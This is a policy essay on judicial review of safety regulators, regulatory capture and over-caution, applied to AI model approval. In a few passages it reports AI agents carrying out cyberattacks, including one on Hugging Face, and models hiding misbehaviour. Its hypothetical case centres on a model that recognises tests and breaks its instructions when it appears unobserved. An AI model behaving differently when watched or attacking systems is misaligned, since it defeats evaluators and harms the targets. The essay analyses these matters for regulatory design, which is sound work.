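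The NRC had done much to earn this deference. It had discussed the uncertainties openly, used the assumption only for a limited purpose, and offset it with cautious assumptions elsewhere, such as that all the volatile gases in the fuel would escape before the site was sealed. An AI regulator that hid its doubts, or based its whole decision on one optimistic guess, could not expect the same deference.

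Less than three weeks later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), the Court set aside the car safety regulator's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The regulator had dropped the requirement because it doubted that people would leave the belts connected. The Court ruled against it mainly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court added that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by reciting the words "substantial uncertainty", and must explain why the uncertainty supports that decision rather than another.

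Two recent judgments changed other parts of this law. For forty years, American courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called Chevron deference after a 1984 case. *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024) ended it, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

*Loper Bright* did not change the deference courts give to an agency's findings of fact and policy choices. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by using words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". One of the Court's examples was a law that lets the NRC define a "substantial safety hazard". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of its discretion and reasoned properly.

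Suppose a US law required approval before a developer "deployed" a model, and a developer gave a new model only to its own staff. A judge would decide whether this counted as deployment, while the regulator would still mainly decide whether the model was dangerous. However, many disputes can be described as either legal or factual. A developer could argue that the regulator had misunderstood the legal term "catastrophic risk", or that it had misjudged the danger. Since *Loper Bright*, the developer has good reason to choose the legal argument.

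*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025) made review more lenient in a different area. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, mainly to carry oil, after producing an environmental report of about 3,600 pages. An appeals court wanted more analysis of the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It said courts should defer substantially to an agency's choices about how far to take such a study, and it repeated the point from *Baltimore Gas* about predictions and scientific judgements.

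The law in that case only requires agencies to study environmental effects and does not prevent them from approving a harmful project. *Seven County* is therefore weaker authority in a dispute over a law that requires a certain level of safety. But it suggests that the Court still does not want judges to redo an agency's technical work, even after the end of Chevron deference.

### When the regulator asks for different evidence

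A new regulator will probably change its mind about what evidence it wants, especially when the technology changes as quickly as AI does. *FDA v Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) is the best guide to when a US regulator can do this without losing in court.

American law forbids the sale of a new tobacco product unless its maker shows that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told makers of e-cigarette liquids that it did not expect them to need long-term studies. It then rejected applications for fruit and dessert flavours because the companies had no strong evidence that these flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. Such evidence could have come, for example, from a randomised trial or a study that followed users over time. An appeals court accused the FDA of sending the companies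 on a "wild goose chase".

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. An agency may change its position if it shows that it is aware of the change, gives good reasons, and considers how much people have relied on the old position. But the Court thought the FDA had not changed its position on scientific evidence, because its earlier guidance was vague and had never promised that any particular kind of study would be enough.

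The FDA did less well on companies' plans for keeping the products away from young people. It had told the companies that these plans were critical, but then did not read them. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to reconsider whether this omission could have made any difference.

Under the judgment, a regulator that tells AI developers exactly which tests it wants gives them grounds to sue if it later wants different ones. Vague guidance is safer in court, but developers can't tell from it what to prepare. A regulator can avoid both problems by publishing clear criteria, announcing changes in advance and explaining them. This takes more work than staying vague but should survive review.

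### "Reasonably satisfied" in Australia

Australia's offshore cases are closer to a dispute over an AI safety case. They concern environment plans, which are separate from safety cases but have to meet a similar test. The regulator, NOPSEMA, must accept a plan if it is "reasonably satisfied" that the plan meets a list of criteria. These include demonstrating that the company will reduce environmental risks to as low as reasonably practicable and to an "acceptable level". In each case below, opponents of a project sued after NOPSEMA had accepted its plan.

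The Federal Court of Australia set out the meaning of "reasonably satisfied" in *Santos NA Barossa Pty Ltd v Tipakalippa* (2022). The energy company Santos wanted to drill up to eight gas wells about 138 kilometres north of the Tiwi Islands. Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder of the Munupi clan, complained that Santos had not consulted the islands' traditional owners. The regulations required Santos to consult anyone whose "functions, interests or activities" the drilling might affect.

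Three appeal judges held that NOPSEMA must have an "evident and intelligible justification" for being satisfied. Judges assess this for themselves, but the word "reasonably" does not set a higher standard. NOPSEMA must also have understood the law correctly, but both it and Santos had read "interests" too narrowly, leaving out the islanders' spiritual and cultural connection to the sea. The court upheld an earlier decision to set the acceptance aside. The judges based their decision on the meaning of "interests" in the regulations and did not rule on whether the drilling was safe.

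The first judge to hear the case had reached the same result for different reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reasonable satisfaction of consultation* (2023) explains that he found Santos had not shown NOPSEMA how it had identified the people it needed to consult, and NOPSEMA had not considered passages in Santos's plan about the islanders' connection to the sea. But he rejected a separate argument that Santos's failure to consult was enough to make the acceptance invalid, because NOPSEMA's power depended on whether it was lawfully satisfied, not on whether it was right.

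According to AUSPUBLAW, a court can overturn a regulator's conclusion that it is satisfied if the regulator misunderstood the legal question, considered something irrelevant, ignored something essential, or reached an unreasonable result. AUSPUBLAW also describes a developing line of cases in which a court can overturn the conclusion because the regulator had too little evidence for it.

NOPSEMA lost again in 2023, over a seismic survey for the Scarborough gas project off Western Australia. NOPSEMA's *Scarborough Court Decision* (2023) explains that the regulator was not satisfied that Woodside's plan identified all the environmental risks, so it accepted the plan with conditions. The Federal Court ruled, again on a point of law, that NOPSEMA had no power to do this when it was not satisfied that Woodside had carried out the required consultation. A regulator with doubts about an AI model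 will often be tempted to approve it and ask for the missing work afterwards, but whether it can do so depends on how the law is worded.

The most relevant judgment for unmeasured risk is the Federal Court of Australia's *Doctors for the Environment (Australia) Incorporated v NOPSEMA (No 2)* (2025). A group of doctors challenged Woodside's plan to produce Scarborough's gas because of the greenhouse gases that customers would release by burning it. Woodside estimated these indirect emissions at 778 million tonnes over the life of the project. The doctors argued that the plan had to define an acceptable level of emissions, though not necessarily as a number, because otherwise NOPSEMA could not judge whether they would be acceptable. The same complaint could be made about AI companies that never define how much risk they will tolerate.

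Justice McElwaine dismissed the challenge. The regulations cover activities ranging from small surveys to huge gas fields, and some effects of these activities cannot be quantified. Companies can therefore choose how to demonstrate that a risk is acceptable, and NOPSEMA "alone" judges whether they have succeeded. The judge added that NOPSEMA may refuse a plan if uncertainty makes it impossible to determine an acceptable level. A regulator with this kind of power can accept or reject a plan without a numerical estimate of the risk.

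He also gave a second reason. Even if the plan did have to define an acceptable level, it had done so by analysing a worst case. Woodside had assumed that all the project's emissions, direct and indirect, would add to the world's total. It compared them with the amount the world could still emit for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C:

878 million tonnes / 235 billion tonnes ≈ 0.37%.

Woodside called this 0.37% share negligible, and NOPSEMA accepted its analysis. The court did not decide whether the share was negligible. Almost any single project's emissions look small next to a global total, so the same comparison would help many companies win approval even if their combined emissions were far too high.

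The doctors also argued that Woodside's promises were too vague. Woodside planned to review each year whether its gas was replacing dirtier fuels such as coal, and to take unspecified "additional management measures" if it was not. The judge held that the regulations allow a company to work out such measures later, and that NOPSEMA could decide whether the promise was good enough. AI developers often make similar promises to add safeguards if a model proves more capable than expected. Under a law like Australia's, a court would probably let the regulator decide how specific those promises had to be.

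The judge noted that the usual "gross disproportion" test may not suit an existential risk such as climate change, a remark that could help opponents of risky projects in future. He did not suggest a replacement or decide the case on this point. Woodside had not put its emissions in its highest category, which calls for the precautionary principle. The doctors did not argue that NOPSEMA had been irrational to accept this classification, so the court never tested it.

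NOPSEMA won again in August 2026, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Wilderness Society Ltd v National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority* (2026). Santos had submitted a plan for the final years of its Reindeer gas platform and the period after production stopped. The law required Santos to show that it could pay the costs arising from the activity. The Wilderness Society argued that these included the cost of eventually removing the platform and pipeline, even though Santos would submit a separate plan for that work.

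Justice Abraham rejected the society's reading because the duty concerned only the activity in the plan. The society's reading would have required a company that wanted to do a seismic survey to show first that it could pay to remove every well and pipeline in the area. The judge decided the case entirely on the meaning of the statute. The society had also relied on an email in which a NOPSEMA employee explained how the authority assessed companies' finances. The judge gave it little weight because the employee had not made the decision and the email was not part of the official reasons.

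The opponents won two of these four cases, both because of the rules on consultation. None of the four courts decided whether the environmental risk was acceptable.

### Britain and the European Union

British judges set aside a regulator's decision as irrational only if no reasonable regulator could have made it, or if its reasoning contains a serious logical error. They are especially reluctant to do so when the decision depends on science.

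In *Mott v Environment Agency* (2016), the agency had limited Mr Mott, who had been catching about 600 salmon a year in the Severn Estuary, to 30 or fewer to protect the salmon population of the River Wye. Nobody could count how many of his fish would otherwise have reached the Wye, so the agency relied on modelling. A High Court judge examined the modelling and found the decision irrational. The Court of Appeal reversed this because courts should allow an expert regulator more discretion on scientific, technical and predictive questions.

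Mott still won on another ground. In 2018 the Supreme Court confirmed that the limits had breached his right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights, because they destroyed most of the value of his fishing right without compensation. The court accepted the agency's science but still examined how heavily the decision burdened one person. An AI developer refused permission to release a new model would probably find this argument harder to make, because it would lose future income rather than a right it already had.

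The EU's leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU banned this use in 1998 because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. The manufacturer sued. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban, even though an official scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health.

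The court asked only whether the EU's institutions had made a "manifest error", abused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion. The institutions did not have to wait until scientists had proved the danger, and they could decide for themselves what level of risk was unacceptable. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that no scientific evidence supported. They could depart from their scientific committee's advice only if they gave reasons that met a similar scientific standard.

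This test would be important if the European Commission ordered a developer to withdraw an AI model. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack in July 2026, so that risk is no longer hypothetical. The Commission would find it harder to defend an order based only on a theory that a model might secretly plan to seize power. Experiments in which similar models hid their misbehaviour would help, because *Pfizer* requires some scientific support but not proof. Judges have yet to decide how similar the models would have to be.

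### An invented refusal

In a hypothetical country, nobody may release a frontier AI model until a regulator is reasonably satisfied that the developer has made the risk of catastrophe as low as reasonably practicable. A developer applies to release a model. In 3,000 tests by the developer's own staff, the model never gave serious help with a cyberattack. The regulator refuses, mainly because it believes the model can often detect when it is being tested.

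The developer goes to court with seven complaints. No court has decided a case like this, but the existing judgments suggest how each complaint would fare:

| The developer's complaint | Likely result | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator never estimated the probability of a catastrophe | Fails, unless the law requires such a finding | *Doctors for the Environment*; Benzene |
| The regulator gave too much weight to signs that the model recognised tests | Fails | *Baltimore Gas*; *Mott* |
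| The regulator misunderstood what the law means by "catastrophe" | Succeeds if the judge agrees | *Loper Bright*; *Tipakalippa* |
| The regulator had promised that in-house tests would be enough, then demanded outside tests without explaining why | Succeeds | *Wages* |
| The regulator did not read the developer's plan for monitoring the model, which it had called critical | Succeeds if the plan might have changed the decision | *Wages* |
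| The regulator's only reason was that the risk was uncertain | Probably succeeds | *State Farm* |
| The regulator had no evidence that any model behaves differently in tests | Probably succeeds | *Pfizer* |

The first complaint depends on who has the burden of proof. Under this law the developer must satisfy the regulator, so the regulator does not have to show that a catastrophe is likely. If the law instead let the regulator block only models that posed a "significant risk", an American court might require the regulator to make the kind of finding that OSHA failed to make.

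The developer probably cares most about the second complaint, which is the least likely to succeed. Suppose the regulator looked at 200 tests. In half of them, the model remarked that it was probably being tested, and it never broke its instructions. In the other half, it made no such remark and broke its instructions eight times. The regulator concludes that the developer's 3,000 clean results may be a poor guide to how the model will behave in real use. Another expert might think that eight minor breaches are not evidence about cyberattacks. A court would see a rational link between the evidence and the refusal, and would not choose between the experts.

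The same regulator could face the sixth complaint if it refused the same model. If it wrote only that "significant uncertainty remains", a judge could not tell why it had refused, or why it had not approved the model for a few selected users instead. The refusal based on the 200 tests is much easier to defend, although the regulator knows no more about the probability of a catastrophe. The regulator also has to put the test results in its decision. The Reindeer judgment suggests that a staff member's email two months later would not count as part of its reasons.

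The FDA's experience shows that the fourth complaint would be weaker if the regulator had said only that in-house tests "may" be enough. The complaint would fail if the regulator had explained the change, for example by pointing out that newer models recognise tests more often than the models it had in mind when it wrote its guidance.

Even if the developer won, the court would normally send the decision back to the regulator rather than approve the model. The regulator could then correct its mistake and refuse again. OSHA eventually got the benzene limit it wanted by doing the missing work. A court challenge also takes time. The Scarborough judgment of 2025 came six months after NOPSEMA accepted the plan, and the Reindeer judgment came fifteen months after. In that time, an AI developer might have replaced the disputed model.

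The same rules would apply if the regulator had approved the model and a campaign group had sued. The group could win if the regulator had misread the law or ignored essential evidence, but it would probably lose if it argued only that eight breaches in 100 tests were too many. Courts would therefore do little to correct a regulator that was consistently too lenient or too strict, as long as it understood the law and explained its decisions well.

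## What biases the judgement towards acceptance or refusal?

A regulator may be too lenient because the industry has steered its decisions to serve industry interests (known as capture), or too strict because inspectors fear being blamed for an accident. Judges rarely overturn a well-explained safety decision, so either bias can last for years without the regulator losing in court.

### How capture works when nobody can measure the risk

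A company can capture its regulator without bribery, because inspectors depend on the company's evidence. The company chooses the tests, runs them and employs most of the people who understand the results. If the law set a numerical limit, inspectors could at least compare the results with a figure that somebody else had chosen. In a goal-setting regime, the company also argues for what counts as safe enough, and an inspector with no independent view may end up checking only that the argument is consistent.

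Staff also move between regulators and industry. Regulators recruit from companies because few other people have the right experience. An inspector who hopes to work for a company later has a reason not to annoy it, but one who used to work in the industry may know where to look for problems.

The law professor James Kwak describes a subtler process, which he calls "cultural capture", where officials adopt an industry's way of thinking because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. They sincerely believe that their decisions serve the public, and if the evidence about a risk is weak, they have little reason to doubt this.

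Industry can also influence relevant good practice, because companies help to write many of the technical standards that inspectors use as benchmarks. If every company leaves out an expensive control, an inspector cannot call it established practice and has to argue for it from scratch. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so whatever they do could become the benchmark.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

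A regulator that accepts nearly every safety case may be captured by the industry it regulates, or inspectors may be raising problems that companies then fix before the formal decision.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a high standard for proving capture. A critic has to show that regulation moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and helped cause it. Even the shift is hard to show if nobody can measure the risk. Carpenter had argued in 2004 that a drug regulator may appear to favour established companies without being captured, for instance because it knows them better.

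Researchers could test for bias by giving identical safety cases to reviewers with and without ties to the industry. A consistent gap between the two groups' judgements would suggest that the ties matter. Researchers could also check whether a regulator relaxed a requirement after new evidence or only after lobbying, and whether its inspectors question reassuring results as closely as alarming ones.

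How well an inspector gets on with managers is a poor test of whether they will enforce the rules. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite found in 1992 that identifying with the industry, sympathising with its problems and being reluctant to get tough were three distinct attitudes among Australian nursing home inspectors.

### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, both enforced safety and leased seabed to oil companies, collecting billions of dollars a year from them. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded in 2011 that revenue had taken priority over safety. It also found that the agency lacked the money and trained staff to oversee deepwater drilling.

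The Interior Department's inspector general found that MMS inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted gifts from companies, including tickets to sports events. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. These findings are good evidence that the office was corrupt, but the investigation did not concern the Deepwater Horizon.

The commission's findings about technical standards are more relevant to safety cases. MMS had adopted many of the American Petroleum Institute's standards as federal rules. The institute also lobbies for the oil industry, and the commission thought its standards increasingly reflected what almost every company could easily achieve. In the 1990s, MMS considered requiring companies to adopt formal safety management systems, but the industry preferred a voluntary approach. MMS's successor made these systems compulsory only after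 the spill.

MMS relied mostly on detailed rules, so capture can also occur outside goal-setting regimes. It is hard to say how much capture contributed to the failure, because an honest regulator with too few experts might have missed many of the same problems.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor led automatic software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

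The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. The House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA also depended on Boeing for information. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and a review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that the FAA did not know enough about how it worked. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

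Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA might have refused if it had known the truth, so the deception does not by itself show that Boeing had captured it. The committee found better evidence of capture in other decisions, where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. Those managers may have had good reasons, but the FAA could not blame their decisions on missing information.

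### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe after mid-air refuelling. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. A Ministry of Defence project team had commissioned the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

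Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who led the official review of the Nimrod aircraft accident, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have prevented it. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ had not yet read BAE's reports when it supported the conclusion that the work was finished.

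The ministry operated the aircraft and also wanted the work finished, so this was not a typical case of capture. The project team chose and paid QinetiQ as its adviser, so an objection from QinetiQ would have delayed its own customer. QinetiQ was independent of BAE but still faced pressure to accept. An AI evaluator hired by a developer or an impatient minister could face similar pressure.

### What a numerical target would have changed

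The FAA had numerical targets when it certified the 737 MAX, but they failed because Boeing's judgement about pilots determined which one applied. FAA guidance allowed a failure with "major" effects up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "catastrophic" one only once in a billion. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. A catastrophic rating would have made the target 10,000 times stricter and ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could bring the aircraft down.

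The Nimrod safety case also sorted hazards into categories of likelihood. It gave the rating "improbable" to a fuel leak in the area where the fire probably started, so a stricter target would not have helped much unless somebody had checked the rating. A rule against accepting a safety case with open hazards would have been more useful.

A target for the probability of an oil well blowout would have had the same weakness, because MMS would have relied on the oil company to estimate it. But a fixed limit on something the crew could measure might have prevented the disaster. Before the explosion, the crew tested whether the cement had sealed the well. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero but rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew explained this away and went ahead. No federal rule required the test or defined a passing result.

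So a target for the probability of a catastrophe would probably not have prevented any of these accidents. An AI regulator might similarly do better with fixed limits on things it can measure, such as how many dangerous requests get past a model's safeguards in a specified test.

### Why an inspector may refuse too much

If an inspector accepts a system and it kills people, there will be an inquiry, whereas the harm from needlessly refusing a safe system is spread over many people who may never hear about it.

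Suppose a system has a probability p of causing an accident. Accepting it costs A if the accident happens, and refusing it costs R if it would have been safe. The inspector should accept if p × A is less than (1 − p) × R, which means that p must be below

R / (A + R).

If an accident would cost society £10 billion and a needless refusal £100 million, refusal is justified when the chance of an accident is above about 1%. But an inspector who feels all the blame for an accident, and only a hundredth of the cost of a needless refusal, will behave as if that refusal cost £1 million, and so will refuse when the chance is above about 0.01%.

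However, an inspector who loses their career over an accident loses the same amount whether it kills a hundred people or a million. If the accident would cost £10 trillion, society's threshold falls to 0.001%. An inspector whose fear of blame stopped growing at £10 billion would still use 0.01%, which is ten times too lenient. The usual bias towards refusal may therefore weaken or reverse for the largest catastrophes. If nobody knows p, outsiders cannot easily tell which threshold the inspector is using.

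### The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce made a similar argument about blame in November 2025. Its leader, Fingleton, listed three causes of high costs and delays in the nuclear industry. The first was risk aversion, which arises because "the system punishes failure but cannot reward success".

The taskforce thought this had turned ALARP into a ratchet. When one plant adopts a new safety feature, inspectors and companies treat it as relevant good practice, and the next plant has to match or improve on it. Standards can keep rising even if nobody has found a greater risk. In 2006, for example, the regulator lowered its targets for radiation doses because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of radiation's danger had barely changed.

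Two of the taskforce's examples concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. Some inspectors objected to its spent fuel pool's position, which is standard for this type of reactor. They cited a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a plant with a fundamentally different design. One alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR accepted the original design after much delay and expense.

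The same reactor also got expensive air filters, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters saved an exposed person 0.0001 millisieverts. Radiation experts usually assume that each sievert adds 5% to a person's risk of fatal cancer, so the yearly benefit to that person was

0.0000001 sieverts × 0.05 = 1 in 200 million.

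ONR's old dose target for the public came from the same assumption. Dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million by 5% per sievert gives 0.02 millisieverts, about a quarter of the dose from a transatlantic flight. ONR meant this only as guidance for inspectors, but the taskforce found that companies and regulators treated it as a goal, so the precise number made over-caution worse.

The taskforce also blamed the companies. Many face little competition, so they have little financial reason to resist an expensive request. Some use consultants who benefit when safety cases are complicated. One company decided against modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike the idea. The regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked it about the idea. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for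 less demanding earthquake protection at a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months.

These examples are good evidence that over-caution happens, but they do not show how common it is. The taskforce did not directly reference the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. Readers therefore cannot easily check whether the inspectors had better reasons than the taskforce's summaries suggest.

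### Replies to the taskforce, and what changed in 2026

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex raise this objection in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They also complain that the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power for granted, never compared it with the alternatives, and paid too little attention to rare but severe accidents. They suspect that the motive is partly military, because Britain needs nuclear skills for its submarines. Their point about the evidence is stronger than their complaint about alternatives, which matters for national policy but does not help decide whether a particular filter is worth its cost.

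The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers note that risks which would now stop a licence application may be acceptable in future. This is an improvement only if the present refusals are mistakes. *Nuclear regulations in transition*, the safety consultancy Adelard's response to the taskforce's interim report, suggests that licensing a design once for a whole series of identical power stations is a more realistic quick gain. This would save money without requiring agreement on a new level of acceptable risk.

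ONR largely cooperated. In its reply to the interim report, ONR (2025) agreed that timely challenge was part of a healthy system, and noted an industry proposal for guidance on how to challenge regulators' judgements. The changes in 2026 included:

- joint principles for applying ALARP, which government, regulators and industry agreed in February;
- a new ONR team to clear up misunderstandings about relevant good practice, partly through workshops, according to ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026);
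- revised guidance to make safety cases clearer and more proportionate; and
- a forum where ONR meets the industry's chief executives to discuss behaviour that causes unnecessary delay, as World Nuclear News reported.

ONR had also drafted looser thresholds for small radiation doses, but the wider programme was moving slowly. In September, Wangmo reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations.

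Some of the reforms could make capture easier. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records that responsibility for sponsoring the regulator would pass on 1 August from the Department for Work and Pensions to the energy department, which also promotes new nuclear power. The UK government also wants more secondments between companies, government and regulators. ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) reports that the government has set up a panel to oversee the reforms, with members from industry and the original taskforce, and ONR's chief executive.

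The industry's advisers have had some influence too. The law firm Burges Salmon noted in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* that the taskforce's proposed replacement for "gross disproportion" was "substantively identical" to the firm's own proposal. But ministers defined the existing phrase instead, which is some evidence against capture. They also announced the changes openly, and ONR can still refuse a licence. MMS had a more direct conflict of interest because it collected money from the companies it inspected, whereas ONR's would come from political pressure to approve more reactors.

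### Industry influence over AI policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which issues policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned companies' influence on academic research, and nine mentioned how companies manage information. Because the study reports experts' concerns, it cannot show how often companies succeeded in influencing policy.

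David Sacks meant a different kind of capture when he applied the term to Dario Amodei's plan for mandatory testing and delays. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A large developer like Anthropic can afford outside tests and resident evaluators more easily than a company trying to catch up. But the plan would delay Anthropic's own models too, and a rule can benefit both an established company and the public. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would have to show that the rules served the public badly and that Anthropic intended this.

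Requiring approval before release could partly protect a regulator from a developer's influence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that a drug company has good reason to behave well because it will need approval for its next product. The company also tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would want for itself.

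Drug regulators can use this power well because they see the tests at about the same time as the company and know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, on which they have decades of data. Carpenter and Ezell think these conditions hold much less well for frontier AI. Developers are reluctant to share information, and a regulator may see a model but not all its tests, or may never see a modified version. Testers also tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined. For example, stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

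A regulator that relied less on the companies would need many staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even established regulators have trouble getting evidence after they approve a product. Companies promised 85 further studies of drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later.

Carpenter and Ezell also warn against over-caution. Someone can always imagine a model ending the world, but they argue that the regulator should not choose the strictest response for that reason alone. It should also consider how people would probably react to the danger.

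### A small pool of experts

The people qualified to judge AI safety arguments often move between research institutes, government and AI companies. Ziosi and 12 others wrote the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law. By the time it was published, one of the 13 writers, who had worked on it at Oxford, had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports of serious incidents under the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had worked on it at Carnegie, was at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an outside adviser to the project, had moved to OpenAI.

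These moves, which the report discloses, are not evidence that anyone changed their advice to please an employer. But a regulator that excluded everyone with recent ties to a developer might have few qualified people left. If it hired people with those ties, critics could question whether its acceptances were favours to former colleagues. They could also question its refusals, because many of these people worked at institutes that study catastrophic risk and may share assumptions about how dangerous AI is.

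### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Even an independent evaluator depends on what a company's staff are willing and allowed to tell it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

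Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

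Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company has legitimate reasons to protect some information, such as security details that could help an attacker. But the researchers fear that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. If staff become reluctant to talk to evaluators, the evaluators may reach a more favourable verdict because they have heard less. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct.

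## Which safeguards make the judgement less arbitrary?

A regulator cannot get rid of disagreement and bias, but it can organise its decisions so that both are easier to notice. Nuclear, offshore and spaceflight regulators all have safeguards for this. Researchers have rarely tested these safeguards as carefully as Ho tested peer review among food inspectors, so most of the evidence comes from single cases where one caught or missed a mistake.

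### Published principles

If inspectors each apply their own standards, a company's result depends on which inspector it gets. Published principles give every inspector the same questions to ask, and let companies and the public see them in advance.

Britain's spaceflight regulator, which licenses rocket launches and spaceports, uses the UK government's ten-page *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*. The document's most practical part is a list of checks for reviewers. Some match what nuclear inspectors look for, such as whether the applicant considered the safest option first and priced each measure fairly. Reviewers also check whether applicants considered partly adopting any measure they rejected as too expensive. The document also settles in advance that public safety takes priority over eight other considerations in the Space Industry Act, including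 national security and the needs of the launch company. An AI law could also settle in advance that public safety comes before other considerations.

Other parts leave a lot of room for disagreement. For instance, the regulator must take account of public concern, but two reviewers could reasonably differ about how much it should count. The government also says the relative importance of the principles may change over time.

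Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, concentrates on procedure. Under its *Assessment Policy* (2024), every team follows the same process, directors review the findings, and any departure from the process must be approved and recorded. This makes the method consistent, but two teams using it can still reach different verdicts.

Principles written for an old technology can also mislead inspectors about a new one. David Petti is vice chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that checks the work of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the transcript of the NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), he describes a company with real data from four or five past reactors, none of which scaled to its own design. The company would have had to build a million-dollar test facility to follow the NRC's guide to the letter, even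 though nobody doubts that its coolant, sodium, can remove heat. Petti wants the NRC's staff to think about what the guide is for. AI inspectors would have this problem more often because their guidance would go out of date faster.

Inspectors who work through a list may also overlook anything that isn't on it. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) advises inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to work out what a good safety case should contain before they read much of the company's. Comparing the two makes omissions easier to spot, and omissions are often the most serious faults. This takes little effort, and an AI inspector could do the same by writing down the ways a model might help an attacker before reading the developer's list.

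### Numbers as guidance

A published number gives inspectors a common reference point, even if they can't measure the risk precisely. The spaceflight regulator uses HSE's general boundaries for the risk to one person. For accidents that could hurt many people, it has two indicative thresholds, based partly on the rules of other countries that launch rockets. The United States allows an average of up to one casualty per 10,000 launches and France one per 50,000. A number makes inspectors more consistent only if they all use the same one, since a rocket with an estimated one casualty per 20,000 launches would pass in the United States and fail in France.

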